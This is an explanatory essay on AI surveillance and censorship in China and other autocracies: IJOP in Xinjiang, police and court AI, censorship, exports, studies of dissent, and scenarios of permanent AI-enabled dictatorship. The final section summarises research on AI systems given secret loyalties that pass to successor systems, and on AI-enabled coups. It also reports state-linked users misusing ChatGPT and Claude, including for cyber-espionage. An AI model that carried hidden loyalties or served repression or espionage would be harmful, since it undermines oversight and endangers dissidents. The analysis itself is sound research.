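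The app listed 36 types of people for officials to pay special attention to. They included unofficial imams and people who had made the pilgrimage to Mecca without permission, but most of the behaviour it treated as suspicious had nothing to do with religion. Officials were to look out for people who used an abnormal amount of electricity, had stopped using a smartphone, had too many children or seldom used their front door. The app also treated 51 internet tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp and many virtual private networks (VPNs), which people use to get around censorship. A person could also attract attention because a relative had a new phone number.

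When the platform flagged someone, it sent an "investigative mission" to an app on an official's phone. If the person had spent too long abroad, for example, the official might ask about the trip and any foreign contacts, and search the person's phone. The official reported whether the person seemed suspicious and needed further investigation. The app also scored officials on how well they completed their tasks and recorded their location when they submitted information.

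A woman whom Human Rights Watch calls Inzhu described one such phone search. Police found WhatsApp on her husband's phone, and he told them it had come with the phone, which he had bought abroad. They asked for a receipt and she sent one. Soon afterwards they took him to a camp.

Leaked government files indicate how often a flag led to detention. In 2019 the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published classified documents known as the China Cables. According to one bulletin, IJOP flagged 24,412 "suspicious persons" in one week of June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to camps and formally arrested 706. The Irish Times' *China Cables* adds that they put another 2,096 under preventive surveillance. Officials locked up 89 per cent of the people in these three groups. They could not find some of the others on the list, and some were dead people whose identity cards someone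 else was using.

China called the documents "pure fabrication", but an expert on classified Chinese papers told ICIJ that they matched the official templates exactly. They also fit later evidence. Human Rights Watch's *China Big Data Program Targets Xinjiang's Muslims* (2020) describes a leaked list of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu prefecture. IJOP had apparently flagged these people, and officials then evaluated them and sent them to camps.

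The IJOP app suggests a cruder system than the one described by the same expert, James Mulvenon, who called IJOP a "cybernetic brain" that replaces human judgement with AI. Much of the platform seems to have followed simple rules, such as investigating anyone who drove a car registered to someone else. AI had a narrower role, with facial recognition used to check whether people matched their identity photographs. Human Rights Watch could not tell how far the central computers used more advanced methods.

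The platform also needed a lot of human labour. From 2014 the authorities sent 200,000 officials to visit people at home, and many later entered what they learned into IJOP. One official lamented that colleagues had worked so hard for the platform that their eyes were red. IJOP also doesn't seem to have had full access to surveillance data from the rest of China. Officials investigating someone who had disappeared from its records could report that the person "has left Xinjiang", which a fully connected national system would presumably have shown already.

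Early versions of IJOP misidentified some people and wrongly classed others as high risk, but Ryan and colleagues report that police were ordered to follow it without question. Official policy was to detain anyone who "ought to be taken". A government that wants to detain large numbers of people may not care much whether its software is accurate.

This evidence is mostly from 2017 to 2019, and outsiders know much less about how the platform works now.

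### Language models in police stations and courts

In 2025 many Chinese police forces announced that they were using DeepSeek models. Police in Weiyuan County, in the western province of Gansu, said their new platform could analyse the movements of suspects and vehicles to help decide where to send officers. The city of Hangzhou added a DeepSeek model to its "City Brain", which combines data from many public services. Police there were already using AI to find people. In 2020 a police newspaper reported that the system had recognised a fugitive in the street and that officers had arrested him within 17 minutes.

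Procurement records show in more detail what officials want from these systems. In 2023 a town in Shanghai's Pudong district ordered software to analyse its camera footage and raise an alarm when a crowd gathered. The document doesn't specify which gatherings would count, and it also asks for software to catch illegal parking and unlicensed street vendors, so one purchase could help the town manage traffic and spot a protest. Ryan and colleagues think the use of generative AI in such systems is still at an early stage. They expect it to be most useful for interpreting large amounts of data and prompting officials to act quickly.

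In October 2025, OpenAI reported that a user with suspected links to the Chinese government had asked ChatGPT to help write a proposal for a system that would compare travel bookings with police records and warn of travel by "high-risk" Uyghurs. The request is good evidence that someone wanted such a system, but it doesn't show that anyone built it.

Chinese prosecutors also use AI. Shanghai launched its "206 System" in 2019 to review evidence and assess how dangerous suspects are. Two academics given access to it found that more than 50 factors went into decisions about detention and bail, including a suspect's occupation, assets and credit history. Prosecutors told defendants the result but not the data or the method behind it. Shanghai's prosecutors have since added several language models. If a model recommends prison and the prosecutor prefers probation, they have to give reasons and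 submit a form to a superior.

Chinese courts convicted 99.7 per cent of defendants in 2024 and acquitted 418 people, so AI can hardly make convictions more likely, but it may make them faster. Anhui province claims that its system cuts the time prosecutors need to review a case by 50 to 70 per cent.

Chinese prison officials use AI to decide which inmates need watching. Panyu Prison in Guangzhou introduced a facial-recognition roll call that flagged prisoners who looked angry, so that a psychologist could intervene. Many psychologists doubt that anyone can reliably read emotions from a face. Prison authorities in Fujian province said in March 2025 that they were using DeepSeek to build profiles of prisoners from their communications, family background and risk assessments.

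Almost all of this information comes from officials and the companies that supply them. Ryan and colleagues did not test the claims in detail, and they warn that some may be marketing or propaganda, since both buyers and sellers benefit from looking advanced. Their report was funded by the Human Rights Foundation, an American campaign group.

### Is there a national social credit score?

China has no national *social credit* score that rises and falls with each citizen's behaviour, though many people believe otherwise. The misconception still appears in research on AI, and Sania and colleagues list social credit as an AI surveillance system that scores behaviour.

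China's social credit system is mostly government records and blacklists, and much of it concerns businesses that evade taxes, sell unsafe food or break other rules. Courts don't need AI to add people to the best-known blacklist of individuals, which contains those who have failed to obey a court judgment, usually by not paying a debt. People on the list can't buy plane tickets or travel on high-speed trains.

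Some local governments in China did experiment with social credit scores. Rongcheng, a city on the east coast, started residents on 1,000 points and added or deducted points for their conduct. These schemes never merged into a national one, and the central government later restricted the penalties that local officials could impose. People also confuse social credit with Sesame Credit, a commercial score that the payment company Ant offers its customers.

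The blacklists can still hurt government critics. Liu Hu, a journalist who had investigated corruption, found in 2017 that he could not buy a plane ticket, because a court had put him on the debtors' list after a defamation case. IJOP was closer to the popular idea of social credit, since it used data on everyday behaviour to flag people for officials to investigate, but it covered only one region.

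### Who censors the Chinese internet?

Chinese law makes internet companies responsible for what their users post, so they need to find forbidden material quickly. Large technology companies such as Tencent and Baidu sell them software to do this.

Baidu's system uses AI to estimate how likely a post, picture or video is to break the rules. It can block clear violations automatically, and it sends doubtful cases to human reviewers, whose decisions help train the AI. Accounts that repeatedly break the rules build up a risk score and face tougher penalties. Tencent's system can also check group chats and announcements on workplace platforms.

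This description comes from the companies' own publicity, but job advertisements support the part about human reviewers. The advertisements are more convincing evidence on this point because a company has little reason to recruit censors it doesn't need. Ryan and colleagues examined more than 100 from 2025 and found companies still looking for people with "political acumen". Most of the jobs paid between 3,000 and 6,000 yuan a month (about $420 to $840) and were open to new graduates. AI handles most of the volume but struggles with satire, coded language and sudden changes in what the Party considers sensitive.

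Similar rules apply to chatbots. A national standard issued in 2025 requires developers to reject any source of training data if more than 5 per cent of it is "illegal or undesirable". They must also inspect at least 4,000 items from each collection of data by hand and test their models with at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk. Forbidden content includes anything that incites people to subvert the state or that harms the country's image. ASPI gave Chinese models 200 politically sensitive images and found that they censored pictures as well as text. Other researchers can repeat that test, so it is some of the best evidence on language-model censorship. This censorship may also be harder for users to notice than the deletion of their own posts, because they may never learn what a chatbot's answer left out.

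AI censorship is weaker in minority languages. DeepSeek and most other commercial models handle Uyghur and Tibetan poorly because the market is too small to justify the cost of improving them. The state has funded some of this work instead. In 2023 China's education ministry set up a laboratory at Minzu University in Beijing to develop models in Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean. Its researchers plan a "public-opinion prevention and control platform" that would follow online discussions and warn officials about them. They also want to use the technology on posts from neighbouring countries. These are mostly research aims, though some systems are already being tested. Companies still advertise for human censors who can read Uyghur and Tibetan.

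### Promoting the official view

A government can also influence opinion by deciding which posts people see first. Since March 2022, Chinese rules have required recommendation algorithms to follow "mainstream values" and spread "positive energy", which usually means praise for Party policies and national achievements. Platforms can push an unwelcome post so far down a feed that hardly anyone sees it, and its author may not realise because the post is still there. In November 2025, the Politburo held a study session on controlling the internet, where it embraced AI as one of the tools, according to the European Values Center's *China Cyberspace Powered by AI*.

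The evidence for the rules is stronger than the evidence for how much they change what each user sees. The platforms don't publish enough data for outsiders to check.

In August 2025, researchers at Vanderbilt University disclosed about 400 pages of internal documents from GoLaxy, a Beijing company with roots in the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences. According to the files, GoLaxy collected social media posts, profiled the people who wrote them, and used AI, including a DeepSeek model, to target them with tailored propaganda from realistic fake accounts. The files describe work in Hong Kong around the time of the 2020 security law and in Taiwan before its 2024 election, and include profiles of more than 100 members of the US Congress.

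GoLaxy denied the researchers' account. Leaked documents are more credible than advertising, but a company can exaggerate in internal plans too, especially when it hopes to impress government clients. The files are stronger evidence that GoLaxy was developing such a system than that its propaganda changed anyone's mind.

### Pursuing critics abroad

China also puts pressure on critics who have left the country. ICIJ's *About China Targets investigation* drew on interviews with 105 people who had been targets. Half said that police or security officers had intimidated and interrogated their relatives in China, sometimes within hours of a protest overseas. Sixty believed that someone was following or watching them, and 19 had received suspicious emails or experienced hacking attempts. Officers don't need AI to threaten relatives. AI could help with some of this pressure, for example by recognising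 faces in photographs of a protest, but these figures don't show that it did.

Chatbot companies provide more direct evidence because they can see what their users ask for. In February 2025, OpenAI said it had banned accounts that used ChatGPT to help write and correct code for a tool that monitored social media. The users said the tool looked for anti-China protests in Western countries and sent reports to Chinese authorities. The tool appeared to run on other companies' models, including an open-weight one from Meta.

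A year later OpenAI described a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who had asked ChatGPT to edit reports on what the user called "cyber special operations". The reports described hundreds of people running thousands of fake accounts to harass critics abroad. In one operation they posed as American immigration officials to frighten a dissident, and in another they spread a false report that a dissident had died. People still did much of the work in these operations, and the user relied on ChatGPT mostly for editing.

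OpenAI can see only how people use its own products, chooses which cases to publish, and competes with Chinese AI companies. But it has records of the conversations it describes, so its account of what users asked for deserves more trust than its judgement about who they were.

In its best-known report on Chinese misuse, published in November 2025, Anthropic said that a state-backed group had used Claude to do most of the work in a cyber-espionage campaign against about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. The same skills could be used to break into an exile's email, but Anthropic did not report that the group had done this.

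### Who sells the tools?

China is the world's largest exporter of AI surveillance technology, according to Ryan and colleagues. In 2019 the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, counted at least 75 countries that used such technology. Chinese companies had supplied 63 countries and American companies 32, and many of the buyers were democracies.

Pakistan, which V-Dem classes as an electoral autocracy, has combined products imported from several countries. In September 2025, journalists and human rights groups published findings from more than 100,000 leaked documents from Geedge Networks, a Chinese company linked to Fang Binxing, who helped design China's internet censorship system. Geedge had sold a similar system to Pakistan, Myanmar, Ethiopia and Kazakhstan. The system lets a government inspect internet traffic, block websites and VPNs, and slow down connections.

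Pakistan's previous system came from Sandvine, a Canadian company. Amnesty International found that the Chinese replacement used equipment from the American company Niagara Networks and software from the French company Thales. A separate system for intercepting calls and messages could monitor at least four million phones at once, and included technology from the German company Utimaco. Most of this isn't AI in any strong sense. The software mainly compares traffic with known patterns, though machine learning can help it recognise a disguised VPN connection.

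Foreign companies have helped China and Russia too. The Associated Press reported in 2025 that IBM had worked with a Chinese defence contractor on policing systems, and that a former IBM partner had sold software to police in Xinjiang. IBM said it had followed the law. The facial recognition system that Reuters investigated in Moscow used chips from Nvidia and Intel.

Xinjiang's main surveillance suppliers were Chinese. A subsidiary of the state-owned military contractor CETC supplied IJOP, and its app used maps from Baidu and facial recognition from Megvii's Face++. ICIJ's *Uighur repression turbocharged by technology, confidential documents show* also links Huawei and the file-sharing app Zapya to surveillance in the region. But some of the DNA sequencers that police bought came from the American company Thermo Fisher, which announced in February 2019 that it would stop selling them to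 police in Xinjiang. Human Rights Watch had reported more than a year earlier that the authorities were collecting DNA from millions of people.

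## Does AI surveillance and censorship reduce dissent?

Police tend to install surveillance where people are already protesting, so the places with the most cameras could also have the most protests, even if the cameras had prevented many others. The most thorough attempt to correct for this suggests that facial recognition has made unrest in China somewhat less likely. But the estimate is imprecise, and large protests have since broken out in some of the most closely watched cities in the world.

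### Facial recognition and unrest in China

In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) combined data on unrest in China with data on government contracts. They took 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020 from GDELT, a database that extracts events from news reports. They also obtained nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 from China's finance ministry. By matching the suppliers with a list of 7,837 facial-recognition companies, they found 28,023 contracts between those companies and police or other security agencies. In one contract, a city police force in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that could cover at least 30 million people, roughly the population of the whole province.

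They then counted unrest and contracts in each of China's prefectures (usually a city and the area around it) every quarter. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, or about 18 events, purchases of facial recognition rose by 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter, or roughly 0.7 of a contract on top of an average of 1.7. Purchases of surveillance cameras rose by about 0.4 standard deviations. In the quarter before the unrest, purchases of facial recognition were only slightly higher than usual, so the police seem to have been reacting to events. A year after buying the technology, the police were hiring fewer officers, and more of the recruits worked at desks.

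To test whether the technology then reduced unrest, Beraja and colleagues needed a cause of unrest that was unrelated to police purchases, so they used the weather. For example, a storm may keep people at home, while a flood may give them something to protest about. An algorithm searched 18 kinds of weather measurement, and combinations of them, for the best predictors of unrest. Local weather was a useful predictor only on days when there was unrest elsewhere in China, presumably because on other days people are unlikely to protest whatever the weather.

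When the weather became one standard deviation more favourable to unrest, prefectures with an average stock of police facial recognition had about 17 extra unrest events. Those with a stock one standard deviation above average had about 13, so the technology cut the effect of the weather by roughly a quarter. Facial recognition combined with cameras cut it by more than half. Cameras alone had no clear effect, and neither did facial recognition bought by hospitals, schools and banks.

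This is good evidence that the software has some effect, but not of how large the effect is. With all control variables included, the standard errors imply that the true reduction could be anywhere from about 2 to 54 per cent. According to MIT News' *How an “AI-tocracy” emerges*, the researchers say they cannot estimate the technology's effect on unrest directly. They also don't claim that China owes its stability mainly to AI.

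Police can't control the weather, but they do choose how much facial recognition to buy, and prefectures that bought a lot of it may have tightened control in other ways at the same time. Deng, Demes and Chen describe in *Xi Jinping's Surveillance State* how the Party merged digital technology with its neighbourhood organisations during these years. If a prefecture bought software and also recruited more neighbourhood monitors, the weather method would attribute the effects of both to the software. Beraja and colleagues checked whether police hiring or local leaders' chances of promotion explained the result and found that neither did, but neighbourhood monitoring is harder to measure.

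The counts of unrest have problems too. Only a quarter of the events were protests, and the rest were demands and threats, such as boycott threats. If officials who bought more surveillance also kept more unrest out of the news, recorded unrest would fall even if real unrest didn't. Beraja and colleagues reply that China generally hasn't censored news of local unrest, and that they found similar results for protests, demands and threats, which differ in political sensitivity.

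They also studied how the contracts affected the companies. A company that won its first security contract after a period of unrest released about 10 more software products over the next two years than it otherwise would have, an increase of 49 per cent. About half of the extra products were for commercial customers. These companies were also three to four percentage points more likely to start exporting, a large effect given how few exported at all. The number of releases is a poor measure of quality. But if the result is right, a government that buys AI to control its population also helps to pay for better AI, which is the cycle that the paper's title refers to.

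### Fewer benefits and more arrests

Better information might also change how a government prevents unrest. *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu 2020) argues that a dictator who can't tell committed opponents from mild critics has to keep nearly everyone content, which means paying for welfare and public services. If surveillance reveals the committed opponents, he can arrest them and spend less on everyone else.

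Xu tested this on the Golden Shield, a police surveillance programme that China began in 1998. The first phase linked population databases to identity checks in places such as hotels, internet cafés and railway stations. When a known petitioner booked a ticket to Beijing, the system alerted the local police, who could stop the journey. A later phase added street cameras. Some counties finished each phase before others, so Xu could compare how they changed.

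After the first phase, counties with a finished system spent between 3.6 and 11.6 per cent more on police, prosecutors and courts than the others, depending on the statistical method. Their welfare spending grew more slowly. In the later phase, counties with the new cameras made about 0.1 more political arrests a year. The average county made only 0.13, so arrests nearly doubled. The same counties had about 2 per cent fewer hospital beds than they would otherwise have had, though the numbers of school pupils and welfare homes hardly changed.

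The evidence on spending is weaker than the evidence on arrests. Xu inferred which areas had finished the first phase early by looking at which police bureaus, about 40 in all, had won awards from the security ministry for excellent work. Police who win awards may also be more active in other ways. For the later phase, Xu had an actual list of pilot counties. The arrests come from a database kept by a US congressional commission, which has only about 4,500 usable cases for 2006 to 2017 and must have missed many others. In these years, the Golden Shield also consisted mostly of ordinary databases and cameras, with little AI.

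More arrests don't necessarily mean less dissent. By 2017 the difference in arrests between the pilot counties and the rest had disappeared. Xu suggests that the police may have run out of activists to arrest, or that activists may have learned to hide. Both explanations fit the arrest figures, but the first would be a success for the government and the second a failure.

### Do people get used to it?

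Xu later tested the effect on dissent more directly, with experiments, a national survey and a comparison based on the 2015 chemical explosion in Tianjin. According to Rutgers' *China Calendar* (2022), which summarises a talk on this work, surveillance discouraged people from taking part in politics. Xu also argued that digital surveillance can spread quickly with little resistance because it intrudes little on daily life.

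However, the effect may not last. In *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?*, Chen and Zhan studied two Chinese pilot projects that happened to coincide with national surveys. New surveillance made people significantly more compliant at first. The effect faded as people got used to the surveillance and revised their view of the risk of disobeying, and stepping up the surveillance did not bring the effect back.

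This concerns everyday obedience, and a person who stops worrying about cameras when breaking a minor rule may still worry about them at a protest. People's reactions may also depend on what they think surveillance is for. Another paper by Chen and Zhan, *When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance?* (2025), used survey experiments with more than 2,000 people to examine how awareness that the state wants control affects their acceptance of more and less intrusive measures.

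### Internet access and killing in Syria

During Syria's civil war, the government could cut off the internet in some areas but not others. Gohdes (2020), in *Repression Technology*, used software to classify records of killings as aimed at particular people or indiscriminate. Areas with more internet access had more targeted killings, and areas with little access had more indiscriminate violence. She argues that a working internet helps a government find its opponents. Cutting it off makes it harder for the opposition to organise, but also leaves the government with less information about whom to attack.

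Early results that Gohdes (2014) presented at a hackers' conference showed that one killing in four was targeted in provinces with full internet access, compared with fewer than one in ten in provinces with none. A higher share doesn't necessarily mean more targeted killings. If the government killed 25 chosen victims in each of two provinces, plus 75 other people in the first and 275 in the second, the targeted shares would be 25 and 8 per cent. The 2020 paper does report an increase in targeted killing, but the government may have cut off the internet where the fighting was worst, in which case the fighting could explain much of the pattern.

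The digital rights group EFF describes a related finding by Gohdes that state killings rose just before and during nationwide shutdowns between 2011 and 2013. Iran's blackout in January 2026, when its forces fired on crowds, fits this pattern. None of this is evidence about AI, but a government with AI surveillance would face the same trade-off.

*Are Digital Technologies Helping Autocrats Stay in Power?* (Political Violence at a Glance, 2022) suggests that digital technology may help explain a worldwide fall in mass killings. Governments are most likely to commit them when crowds are in the streets, so technology that prevents crowds from forming may also prevent massacres. Changing norms and legal bans may also have contributed, according to the article. If its explanation is right, a government could look less brutal because its surveillance had improved.

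### Comparisons between countries

In the cross-country study *Digital Repression in Autocracies*, Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright (2020) report that autocracies that use digital repression face a lower risk of protest than those that don't (quoted in Democracy Digest). They also wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that 37 of 91 dictatorships collapsed between 2000 and 2017, and that the survivors had used more digital repression on average.

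This doesn't show that digital repression kept them in power, because a rich, well-organised dictatorship can afford better surveillance and is probably harder to overthrow anyway. The measures also include website blocking and internet shutdowns, which may involve no AI. Having the technology doesn't mean a government will use it for repression. Daminov, who compared 83 non-democratic regimes, notes that some technologically advanced ones seldom use covert repression, while some less advanced ones use it much more.

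### What does censorship do to people's views?

The best experiment on Chinese censorship predates chatbots. David Yang, who also worked on *AI-tocracy*, and Yuyu Chen gave Beijing university students free access to the uncensored internet and followed about 1,800 students for 18 months. Nearly half of those offered access never used it, and those who did spent almost no time on foreign news. But when some students were temporarily rewarded for reading foreign news, they kept reading it after the rewards stopped, and they became more critical of the government. So censorship had affected what the students believed, partly because most of them didn't want to get around it.

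Censorship can backfire when people notice it. China blocked Instagram during the 2014 Hong Kong protests, and William Hobbs and Margaret Roberts found that many users responded by getting VPNs, which also let them read other sites that had been blocked for years.

Chatbot censorship is harder to notice, so it may be less likely to backfire. In a 2026 study, Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu asked Chinese and foreign language models 145 political questions. The Chinese models refused more often, gave shorter answers and made more mistakes. This fits ASPI's tests with sensitive images, but both studies measured only the models' answers, not whether those answers change what users believe or make them less likely to protest. To test that, researchers would need something like Chen and Yang's experiment, but with chatbots.

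### Protests under heavy surveillance

On 24 November 2022 an apartment fire in Urumqi, the capital of Xinjiang, killed at least ten people. Many people in China believed that Covid barriers had stopped the victims from escaping, which officials denied. Crowds protested in Urumqi the next day, and then in Shanghai, Beijing and other cities. Some protesters held up blank sheets of paper to mock the censors, and some in Shanghai called for Xi Jinping to step down. Urumqi was probably one of the most heavily watched cities in the world, since it had been at the centre of the police campaign that used IJOP.

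Surveillance didn't prevent these protests, but it seems to have helped the police find participants afterwards. Officers detained at least dozens of people. China has had no similar wave of protests since, perhaps because people learned that a mask and a crowd would not keep them anonymous. But the government dropped most of its Covid rules on 7 December, which removed the main grievance at about the same time, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

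Crowd size also matters. If a city's police have enough officers to question 500 people, each person in a crowd of 1,000 has a 1 in 2 chance of being questioned, but in a crowd of 50,000 the chance is 1 in 100. Facial recognition might identify all 50,000, but the police still wouldn't have enough officers to question them. Surveillance should therefore be best at stopping small protests before they grow, and much worse at stopping a sudden wave of protests across many cities. That would fit both the weather study and the events of 2022.

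Smaller protests still occur in China. Freedom House, an American organisation that promotes democracy, has recorded thousands since mid-2022, many by workers owed wages or by people who bought homes that developers never finished. Few challenge the Party's rule, and officials often tolerate complaints about wages and housing, so these protests don't show that open opposition is safe.

Iran has had less success with its surveillance. In September 2022 Mahsa Amini died after the morality police arrested her over her headscarf, and the protests that followed lasted for months. Human rights groups counted about 500 deaths and many thousands of arrests. Many women in Tehran kept going out without a headscarf even after the police began using cameras to enforce the dress code. In December 2024 the government postponed a harsher dress code law. The cameras also didn't prevent the protests of January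 2026.

Iran's surveillance is patchier than China's, so its failures are weaker evidence of what a better system could do. The protests in both countries show that people will sometimes protest even when they have good reason to expect the police to identify them. They don't prove that surveillance has no effect, because nobody can count the protests that would have happened without it.

### Does less protest mean more support?

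Nobody outside the Chinese government can reliably count protests in China. China's police ministry reported 87,000 public disturbances in 2005 and then stopped publishing the figure. The blogger Lu Yuyu and his girlfriend, Li Tingyu, later kept their own count from social media and recorded nearly 29,000 protests in 2015 alone, about three times as many events as GDELT has for seven years. Police detained them in 2016, and a court sentenced Lu to four years in prison. If surveillance also stops people from counting protests, a fall in recorded unrest is even harder to interpret.

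People who don't protest may still not support the government. In a 2024 paper, Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Steven Schick studied this in China with a *list experiment*, which lets people give an opinion without revealing it to the interviewer. Half the respondents see a list of statements and say only how many they agree with. The others do the same with a list that has one sensitive statement added, such as one supporting the Communist Party. If the first group agrees with 2.0 statements on average and the second with 2.6, about 60 per cent of people must agree with the added statement, but nobody can tell which ones.

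More than 90 per cent of respondents expressed support for the Party when asked directly, but the list experiments put support at between 50 and 70 per cent. This gap is a reason for caution about other surveys in China, including those that Chen and Zhan used, because people who say they comply may only be afraid to say otherwise. The experiments also suggested that fear of repression keeps about 40 per cent of Chinese citizens from joining protests against the government. They don't show how much of that fear comes from facial recognition and how much from informers, employers or the ordinary police.

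## Could more advanced AI make a dictatorship permanent?

A dictator whose people are too frightened to protest can still lose power to his own colleagues. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, Svolik counted 316 authoritarian leaders who lost office between 1946 and 2008 by means other than natural death, election or orderly succession. He could establish how 303 of them fell.

| How the leader lost power | Leaders | Share |
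|---|---|---|
| Removal by insiders | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

The insiders came from the leader's inner circle, the government or the security forces.

A dictatorship can outlast its dictator, so the table makes dictatorships look more fragile than they are. When Leonid Brezhnev replaced Nikita Khrushchev in 1964, the Soviet Communist Party stayed in charge. *Autocratic Breakdown* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014) describes two other outcomes. After Zine El Abidine Ben Ali fled Tunisia in 2011, members of the elite who had supported him helped move the country towards democracy. The fall of the Shah of Iran in 1979 brought in a very different autocracy led by clerics. The table also leaves out natural deaths, which any permanent dictatorship would have to survive.

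Some researchers think that advanced AI could protect a dictatorship from most of these dangers and so produce *lock-in*, a situation that is extremely hard to end. Their arguments are forecasts about AI that could replace soldiers, officials and most workers, and no government has such AI now.

### Soldiers and colleagues

In December 1989 the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu called a rally in Bucharest to condemn riots in another city. The crowd of about 100,000 turned on him. He promised higher salaries and then ordered the security forces to clear the square, but protests spread across the country and the army refused to keep using force. He was arrested within three days, and soldiers shot him and his wife after a brief military trial.

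An army strong enough to save a dictator can also overthrow him. Ben Ali, who took power in a coup, kept his army small and poorly equipped, presumably to prevent another. This may have prevented a coup, but protesters forced him from power.

If a few people could command a large force of armed drones and robots, a ruler would not have to rely on conscripts being willing to fire on a crowd. Feldstein's *Artificial Intelligence and Digital Repression* already lists help with the loyalty of a ruler's agents as one of AI's advantages for autocrats. This help is limited at present because software can identify a protester, but a person still has to make the arrest.

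*AI-enabled coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three ways a small group could seize power, including in a democracy. A leader could make military and government AI obey him instead of the law. Someone who builds these systems could give them a secret loyalty, which they might pass on to later systems they help design. Or a group could temporarily have sole use of AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking and designing weapons.

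A dictator could use the same methods against his allies. Svolik distinguishes between rulers whose allies can still threaten to remove them and rulers who have become too powerful for that, such as Stalin after his purges. He expects the second kind to be rare, because a ruler has to win several struggles with his allies to become that powerful. AI could let a ruler skip most of those struggles. Once his allies could no longer call on any soldiers, they would have no means of removing him.

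Machines that obey one man still need people to build and update them. The threat to the ruler would come from perhaps a few hundred engineers instead of an army. They would be easier to watch than soldiers, but a single engineer who secretly made the software loyal to someone other than the ruler could do more harm than a mutinous regiment. If AI could write and check its own code, the ruler would need fewer engineers, but he would have to trust the AI's reports about itself.

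A ruler's colleagues might also see the danger and refuse to hand over the armed units and data they control. Ministries have reason to be wary of a complete surveillance system, since whoever runs it can watch ministers too. Zhou Yongkang, China's former security chief, was sentenced to life in prison in 2015 during Xi Jinping's anti-corruption campaign, and his control of the police had probably alarmed other leaders. Such rivalry may help explain why Xinjiang's police platform lacked full access to data from the rest of the country. Better AI can combine messy databases, but ministers could still refuse to share theirs unless the ruler was secure enough to order them to, as Stalin was in his later years.

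### When the ruler dies

The economist Bryan Caplan treats succession as the main weakness of totalitarian states, which try to control nearly every part of life. In "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), he asks whether such states have been short-lived by nature or by luck. In an extract he posted on Econlib (2005), he notes that war ended Hitler's rule after less than 13 years, whereas in China a successor, Deng Xiaoping, let people return to fairly normal lives after Mao died.

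Caplan thinks totalitarian rulers need successors who still believe in the system, but these rulers also have to keep up with freer countries, so future leaders learn how people live elsewhere and may lose their faith. A totalitarian world government would not have this problem, because there would be no other countries to learn about.

AI might remove a dictatorship's need for a human successor. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AGI could preserve a detailed set of goals and run institutions that pursued them for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. Unlike people, who change their minds and die, an AI can be stored as a computer file that stays the same. The institution would keep several copies of its original AI in different places, compare them regularly and correct any copy that differed from the majority.

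Suppose the AI fills 8 trillion bits and each bit has a one-in-a-million chance of corruption in a year. A single copy would pick up about 8 million errors annually. With five copies, an error survives only if at least three of them fail at the same bit, which has a chance of about 10 × (10^-6)^3, or 10^-17. Across the whole file, that is one lasting error every 12,500 years. (Real copies can fail together, for example in a war, which is why they would have to be far apart.)

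An exact copy of a ruler's goals may still be unclear about situations he never imagined. Deng claimed to be following Mao while undoing much of what Mao had done. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that the institution could restart a stored copy of the original AI and ask it what to do. That would prevent gradual drift, but it assumes the ruler's engineers could give an AI his goals accurately. Nobody yet knows how to do that reliably, though this objection largely disappears if researchers solve the problem.

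The dictator's colleagues might oppose an immortal AI successor, because many people serve a dictator partly in the hope that they or their children will do well under the next one. But AI could also help them. According to Svolik, dictatorships are violent partly because no independent authority can make a ruler and his allies keep their bargains. An AI that all of them trusted could enforce a deal to share power, and a stable committee might be harder to overthrow than one man.

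Finnveden and colleagues argue that a permanent dictatorship would be possible, but they don't claim that it is likely. It would need to be dominant enough that no outside power could destroy it.

### An economy that doesn't need its people

Rulers usually need their populations to work, pay taxes and fight, which gives ordinary people some power even without elections. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose this power without anyone planning a coup. Each company or ministry would replace workers with AI because the AI was cheaper or better, until the state drew most of its income and strength from machines. A strike would then achieve little, and the government would have less reason to pay for schools or hospitals.

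Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, examines an extreme scenario in which human-level AI concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions. He presents it as a tail risk, an improbable but very damaging outcome.

Oil states are the nearest existing comparison. Gulf monarchies get much of their revenue from oil and gas, tax their citizens lightly and give them little say in government. They also spend generously on those citizens, which is mildly reassuring. But the rulers may do so because unrest could still threaten them, and if so, they might spend less once an AI police force could suppress it.

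Economic dependence already does little to restrain some dictatorships. A famine in the 1990s killed at least hundreds of thousands of North Koreans, and the Kim family kept power. But isolation has left North Korea poor and backward, which most autocrats don't want. AI could let them have both tight control and a modern economy, though they would still depend on their chip suppliers for years to come.

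### What would it cost to read every message?

East Germany's secret police had tens of thousands of officers and even more informers, but could closely follow only a fraction of the population. A language model could read every message people send. If each of China's 1.4 billion people sent 50 messages a day, and each message were 40 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), that would be 70 billion messages, or 2.8 trillion tokens, a day.

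In 2025 Google charged $0.10 to read a million tokens with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of its cheapest models. At that price, reading all the messages would cost $280,000 a day, or about $102 million a year. Anthropic charged $5 per million tokens for Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger model, in late 2025, which would raise the cost to $14 million a day, or $5.1 billion a year. The researcher Adrian Zenz estimated that China spent nearly $200 billion on domestic security in 2017, so even using Opus 4.5 would cost less than 3 per cent of that.

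China would not need new data centres for this either. Liu Liehong, head of China's National Data Administration, said that people and companies in the country were using more than 30 trillion tokens a day by the end of June 2025. That is over ten times the number needed. The government would first have to obtain the messages, which is easy with WeChat because it doesn't use end-to-end encryption, and harder with apps that do.

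Acting on the results is much harder. If the model wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of harmless messages, it produces 70 million false alarms a day. If each one took an officer an hour to look into, the state would need almost nine million officers working eight-hour days for this alone, compared with the roughly two million police China has now.

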